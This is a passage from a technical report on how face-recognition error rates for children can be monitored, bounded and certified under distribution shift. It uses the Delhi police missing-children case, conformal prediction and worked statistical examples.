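After an alarm, an agency can try to reproduce the change on old photo pairs with known labels, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They separate changes in the population from faults in the data because the two need different repairs. At a gate, the agency could give children more weight in the old sample to match the current mix of travellers, then blur the photos to imitate a faulty camera. It could compare the resulting error rates to decide whether to clean the lens or ask for newer photos.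 This works only if the old sample includes children of similar ages, with similar time gaps between their photos.

A small number of new labels can also help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. To limit false alarms, the method raises an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a chosen amount. Officers could supply the true labels for a gate by checking a random sample of children, although they make mistakes with children's photos too.

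### The Delhi police's search for missing children

Judges in Delhi exposed the failure of a face recognition system by repeatedly asking for results. In February 2018, the Delhi High Court told the police to test face recognition on missing children for two weeks and report back, according to Business Standard's *Police to try using software to track missing children*. The charity Bachpan Bachao Andolan had offered the software for free.

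The trial began in April. Identity Week, citing a ministry affidavit, reports that police ran the software on about 45,000 children and that it recognised 2,930 as missing within four days. The World Economic Forum's *India is using facial-recognition to reunite missing children with their families* (2018) presented this as a success.

Later reports to the court were much less favourable. In August 2018, during a case about missing women, the police's lawyer said the software was "not good" and gave "only two per cent match", according to NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018).

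The Delhi High Court returned to missing children while hearing the petition of a father whose 13-year-old daughter had disappeared in 2014. In its order of 28 November 2018, *Sadhan Haldar v. The State NCT of Delhi & Ors* (2018), the court widened the case and demanded figures on missing children from every district. The next month the judges asked how many times the police had used the software since 2016, according to The Hans India's *Take steps to trace missing kids promptly* (2018). By the end of January 2019 they had learned that the software had not helped solve any missing-child case. India TV reported that 19,916 children had gone missing in three years and 5,160 remained untraced.

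In August 2019 the court asked why the software had matched fewer than 1% of the children. Business Standard's *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software* (2019) reports two answers. The ministry said the software was so poor that it sometimes matched missing boys with girls. The police said they had data on missing children from only a few states.

The evidence for the failure is fairly good, since it comes from the police and the ministry, but the figures come from press reports of the hearings. The November 2018 order doesn't mention the software. The reports don't explain how the software could produce 2,930 matches in the trial and yet, according to a later statement, have solved no cases. Perhaps few of the matches were ever confirmed.

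A search can succeed only if the collection contains a photo of the right child, so the figures of 2% and under 1% are not error rates, despite NDTV's headline. If the collection held photos of 1% of the missing children, even perfect software could match no more than 1% of them. To measure the software's accuracy, the police would have needed to search for children they knew were in the collection.

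Matches between boys and girls are clearer evidence of error, because police records already gave each child's sex. Counting them gives a minimum number of false matches. If the software ignored sex, about half of its false matches would pair a boy with a girl. It probably confuses children of the same sex more often, so the true total would be more than double the number of boy-girl matches.

Other records can expose false matches in the same way. The exam-preparation site Civilsdaily reports that a 2026 check of 205 people whom the Delhi police's software had placed at a protest found that at least 25 were in prison on the dates in question.

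None of the reports on the missing children breaks down the results by the child's age or the age of the photo, so they can't show how much the children's growth contributed. It may have mattered in long-running cases. The girl whose father brought the petition was 13 when she disappeared and would have been about 18 by the hearing in August 2019.

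## What can be guaranteed about untested faces

Monitoring finds errors only after children have started using a gate. To know beforehand how high the error rate could be, an agency needs an error bound as well as the average measured on test pairs. A bound is a limit that the true error rate stays below, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. If a matcher wrongly rejects 3 of 100 children, its measured false non-match rate (FNMR) is 3%. The 95% upper bound is 7.6%, because a matcher with a true rate of 7.6% would wrongly reject three or fewer children in about one such test out of 20.

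### How many people a bound needs

The simplest bound is the 3/n rule. If a test of n independent impostor pairs produces no false match, the true false match rate (FMR) is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of no false match at an FMR of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Certifying an FMR below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 pairs with no false match. A single false match raises the limit to about 4.7/n and the number of pairs needed to about 47,000.

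Measuring an error rate precisely takes far more data than showing that it is low. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for the number of pairs needed to be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within 10% of the true one: divide 370 by the rate. A false match rate of 0.01% therefore requires 3.7 million pairs.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. With one photo each, 246 children make 30,135 pairs, which would be enough to certify an FMR of at most 0.01% if the pairs were independent. But each child appears in 245 of them. Suppose that one child in 500 has a face that the network falsely matches with a tenth of all other children. The true FMR is then at least 0.04%, four times the certified limit, yet a sample of 246 children has about a 60% chance of including no such child. In the worst case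 that Fogliato and colleagues allow for, impostor pairs from 246 people give only as much information as 123 independent pairs, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 2.4%.

The true value usually lies between these extremes. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured it for IJB-C, a public face benchmark with 3,531 people and 15.6 million impostor comparisons. They repeatedly resampled the people, recorded how much the FMR varied, and calculated how many independent comparisons would produce the same variation. They found 1.2 million at an FMR of 0.01% and 2.7 million at 0.0001%. The comparisons are closer to independent at strict thresholds because false matches there are rare and mostly unconnected.

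Testers commonly want a test to produce at least 10 or 30 false matches before they report an FMR. The next table shows how many people that takes if every pair of people is treated as independent. Pairs aren't fully independent, so a real test needs more people.

| FMR to report | People needed for 10 false matches | People needed for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 142 | 246 |
| 0.01% | 448 | 776 |
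| 0.001% | 1,415 | 2,450 |
| One in a million | 4,473 | 7,747 |

The 330 Clarkson schoolchildren are enough for 0.1%, but only as a single group. A separate limit for six-year-olds needs that many six-year-olds.

The people in the test must also be new to the network. Dai and colleagues tested one network on a large set of celebrities, then removed those who also appeared in its training data. Removing them raised the false non-match rate from 0.46% to 1.65% at a false match rate of 0.01%, and from 1.38% to 19.14% at a false match rate of one in a million. Training had already separated these people, so the original test had too few high similarity scores between different people, which made the threshold too low.

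### A straight line through the school results

A test covers only certain ages and time gaps, no matter how many people it includes, and readers may want to extend its trend beyond them. If Singh and colleagues had stopped after four years, they would have had only their first two average true accept rates (TARs), 98.52% and 95.68%. The table shows two ways of extending that drop and compares the results with their later measurements.

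| Time gap | Straight line | Bell-curve model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–6 years | 92.8% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| 6.5–8 years | 90.0% | 78.6% | 71.3% |

The straight line predicts about a third of the wrong rejections at the longest gap. The bell-curve model assumes that genuine scores follow a bell curve whose mean falls at a steady rate. It does better, but its predicted rate of wrong rejections is still seven points too low.

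Both models fit the first two averages perfectly, so those averages give no reason to prefer one to the other. Testing a million children over the first four years would remove almost all the uncertainty about those averages, but the straight line's prediction of 90.0% would be just as wrong.

### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for a system that moves from one kind of data to another. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling error, it is

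ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d + λ

Here ε_T is the error rate on the new data (children) and ε_S is the error rate on the old data (adults). The distance d measures how much the two kinds of data differ, and λ, the best joint error, is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on both.

We can use the invented score curves from the start of the report to show what the terms mean at a gate. We assume equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, and the possible rules are all the thresholds the gate could use.

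- **Error on adults.** At the threshold of 0.309, the system gets 0.08% of adult pairs wrong.
- **Distance.** Two thresholds give different answers only for pairs that score between them. The distance is twice the largest difference between adults and children in the share of pairs lying between any two thresholds. Here the largest difference is between 0.04 and 0.575, where 24.7% of adult pairs lie but 75.3% of the children's pairs. Half the distance is therefore 50.6 percentage points.
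- **Best joint error.** A threshold of 0.26 gives the lowest sum of the adults' and children's error rates, 4.9%.

The bound on the error rate is 0.08% + 50.6% + 4.9%, or about 56%. The true error rate on these children is 6.5%, so the bound holds, but it is no use to an agency because tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%.

An agency can measure the error on adults with labelled adult pairs, and the distance with unlabelled scores. Measuring the best joint error, λ, requires labelled pairs of children, because it depends on how well the best rule would do on them. When the twins in the previous section swapped passports, the error rate rose from zero to 1% even though the distance was zero, so λ accounts for the whole increase.

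If the agency had enough labelled images of children to estimate λ, it could measure the error rate on children directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for guaranteeing performance. It also shows how labelled images of children can help in training. If a developer gives children's errors a weight α and adults' errors a weight 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the children's error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). Giving children half the weight halves this limit compared with giving them none.

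### Conformal prediction and the choice of threshold

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives much tighter guarantees. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score curves. In general it outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. At a gate, it can set a threshold that limits FNMR:

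1. Collect the scores of n genuine pairs that played no part in training. These are the calibration pairs.
2. Choose the highest acceptable FNMR, α.
3. Calculate k = α(n + 1) and round it down.
4. Use the kth lowest calibration score as the threshold.

If a new genuine pair comes from the same source as the n calibration pairs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The gate rejects the pair only if its score takes one of the k lowest places, which happens with probability at most α. With 999 calibration pairs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest calibration score. With fewer than 19 pairs at the same α, k is zero, and the gate can meet the guarantee only by accepting everybody.

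This guarantee holds on average across travellers but can fail badly for a particular group. Suppose children who have grown make up 5% of both the calibration pairs and the travellers, and the invented curves are the same as before.

| Thresholds | Adults' FNMR | Children's FNMR | Overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.463 for everybody | 2.4% | 54% | 5% |
| 0.503 for adults, 0.253 for children | 5% | 5% | 5% |

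With one threshold, the gate meets its 5% guarantee but rejects more than half of the children. Calibrating each age group separately fixes this, but the children's lower threshold then accepts 4.2% of their impostor pairs.

If children's share of genuine travellers rises to 20% in the holidays, the single threshold of 0.463 gives an overall FNMR of about 13%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration pair:

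w = share of such pairs in use / share of such pairs in calibration

Each child's pair gets a weight of 20/5 = 4 and each adult's pair 80/95 = 0.84. The threshold is now the score below which 5% of the total weight lies, apart from a small correction for the new pair. It falls to 0.365, and the overall FNMR returns to 5%. The threshold is less reliable, however, because it depends more on a few heavily weighted pairs. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², 1,000 calibration pairs would be equivalent to about 680 equally weighted ones.

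Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. The right weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

### A guarantee for false matches

Limiting false matches is harder because the same person can appear in several calibration pairs. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) tested a standard bound that treats the pairs as independent and should fail in 5% of calibration samples. It failed in up to 55% of them.

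Khazem also proved that a threshold fixed in advance cannot guarantee a very low FMR for every possible population. The calibration sample may contain nobody who resembles many other people, and the next traveller may be such a person. His solution is to compare the traveller with the people in the calibration sample as well. If the sample has 1,000 people with one photo each, adding the probe and reference photos makes 1,002 photos and 501,501 pairs. For an FMR of 0.01%, the system accepts the traveller only if the probe and reference photos score among the top 50 of all these pairs. An impostor who resembles everybody also gets high scores against the calibration people, so the claimed match ranks lower.

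The method worked almost exactly as promised in Khazem's tests, which used photos of objects, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, not faces. It worked less well when the calibration photos came from six categories of products and the test photos from six others, with false match rates ranging from 0.33 to 2.48 times the target. Calibrating on adults and then admitting children likewise breaks the assumption that calibration and test photos come from the same population. The guarantee also does not cover deliberately chosen lookalikes.

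### When no calibration pair has an eight-year gap

Suppose an agency's calibration pairs are photos taken up to six years apart, and a girl arrives with a photo taken eight years ago. Reweighting can correct for a shortage of eight-year pairs only if the calibration data include some. With none, the weight for her pair would be a positive number divided by zero. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues excludes this case because it requires every kind of pair that occurs in use to be possible in the calibration data.

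Calibrating by group doesn't help her either. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, point out that standard group-by-group methods give an infinite threshold to a group without data, so every answer stays possible. At a gate, that would mean letting everybody through. They instead predicted the missing thresholds from the weights of the network's output layer. On ImageNet, a collection of photos of objects and animals, this raised coverage for the worst-covered group by 5.8 percentage points. The method doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular group, and a face network has no row of output weights for "eight-year gap" from which to predict a threshold.

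Barber and colleagues dropped the assumption that old and new data come from the same source, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). Their bound, as *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives it, is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ · dᵢ

Each dᵢ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if calibration pair i and the new pair swapped places. The weights wᵢ add up to less than 1, so if every dᵢ is 0.02, a 95% guarantee becomes a guarantee of at least 93%. The bound still holds for the girl with the eight-year-old photo, but the agency cannot calculate it because nobody knows the dᵢ.

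Newer results replace the missing data with an assumption about the size of the shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive limits for new data without labels, provided that the inputs for each label have shifted by a bounded amount. Their method loses less coverage under shift but gives vaguer answers. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes a maximum shift that the user chooses or estimates from samples. A maximum estimated from four years of school photographs would have the same problem as the straight line.

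Coverage can fall far below its target when the assumption behind the guarantee fails. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to five models for kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage for all five was between 20% and 25% on patients from a different hospital database.

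### Refusing outside an operating range

A system can abstain when its performance on a case cannot be guaranteed. At a gate, it would check the child's age and the age of the photo before comparing the faces, and send the child to an officer if testers had not certified that combination.

Suppose an agency tests a matcher on children with different time gaps, using one genuine pair per child. All the numbers are invented.

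| Time gap | Share of child travellers | Children tested | Wrongly rejected | 95% upper bound on FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 1–2 years | 25% | 1,000 | 12 | 1.9% |
| 2–3 years | 20% | 1,000 | 25 | 3.5% |
| 3–4 years | 15% | 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 4–5 years | 15% | 0 | – | 100% |

The gate accepts only time gaps whose upper bound is within the permitted FNMR.

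| Permitted FNMR | Longest gap the gate handles | Children sent to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 years | 15% |
| 5% | 3 years | 30% |
| 2% | 2 years | 50% |
| 1% | 1 year | 75% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% |

Some of these refusals are due to the matcher's error rate and others to too little testing. With a permitted FNMR of 5%, the gate turns away children with gaps of three to four years, although their measured rate is only 3%, because a test of 100 children is too small to rule out a rate above 5%. If the agency tested 1,000 and again found 3%, the upper bound would fall to about 4%, and the share sent to an officer would drop from 30% to 15%. But if the true FNMR for the one-year group were 0.8%, the agency would need a better matcher to meet a limit of 0.5%, however many children it tested.

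Each bound in the first table has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all four tested groups are right, the agency could use a 98.75% bound for each, which would send more children to the officers.

Refusal has its own costs. It always falls on the same children, those with older photos, and officers make mistakes with them too.

The refusal rule can itself become outdated. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems with a certified error limit that decline uncertain cases. In one test, an automated assistant received some requests outside the topics it could handle. When these rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of its answers were right. Exact reweighting raised that to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of cases. Reweighting could not help when the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, which is closer to what growth does to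 scores. Recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy after a small change, but the system then answered about half as many cases. After a larger change, it answered none.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) presents algorithms that can reject a whole dataset. They take labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and can stop without producing a model if they detect a significant shift. They are efficient for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a face matcher.

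### Whether formal guarantees are worth having

One objection is that guarantees hold where they are least needed. An agency with thousands of labelled pairs of children's photos, at the right ages and with the right gaps between photos, already knows the error rate quite well. An agency without them gets a bound of 100%, or one that depends on an assumption it can't check.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual conformal guarantee, because it averages over all the calibration sets that a user might have drawn. Even when the guarantee is valid, the one set a user has can give an error rate above α. With 99 calibration pairs and an α of 10%, one set in 20 would give a threshold with a true FNMR above about 15%. More calibration pairs can fix this, since with 9,999 the figure falls to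 about 10.5%.

The reply is that a failed guarantee identifies the missing data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes measuring, before anyone relies on a conformal guarantee, how much of a system's work falls in conditions with too little data. It builds on the Good–Turing method, which in its simplest form estimates the share of future cases in unseen categories by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the sample size. If an agency sorts 2,000 child travellers by age, time gap, sex and camera, and 60 combinations occur only once, about 3% of future travellers will have a combination it has never recorded.

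The reply is the stronger argument if agencies treat "no guarantee" as a result and act on it. They can use the calculations to turn a vague worry about children into a specific number of children to test. Showing that FNMR is below 5% for eight-year gaps requires testing at least 59 children, and more if the matcher fails to recognise even one. MagFace would almost certainly fail such a test, judging by its results on the schoolchildren.

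A passport agency with an archive like the one Michalski used could run each new matcher on its old photos before using the matcher on children, so it wouldn't have to wait eight years for the data.
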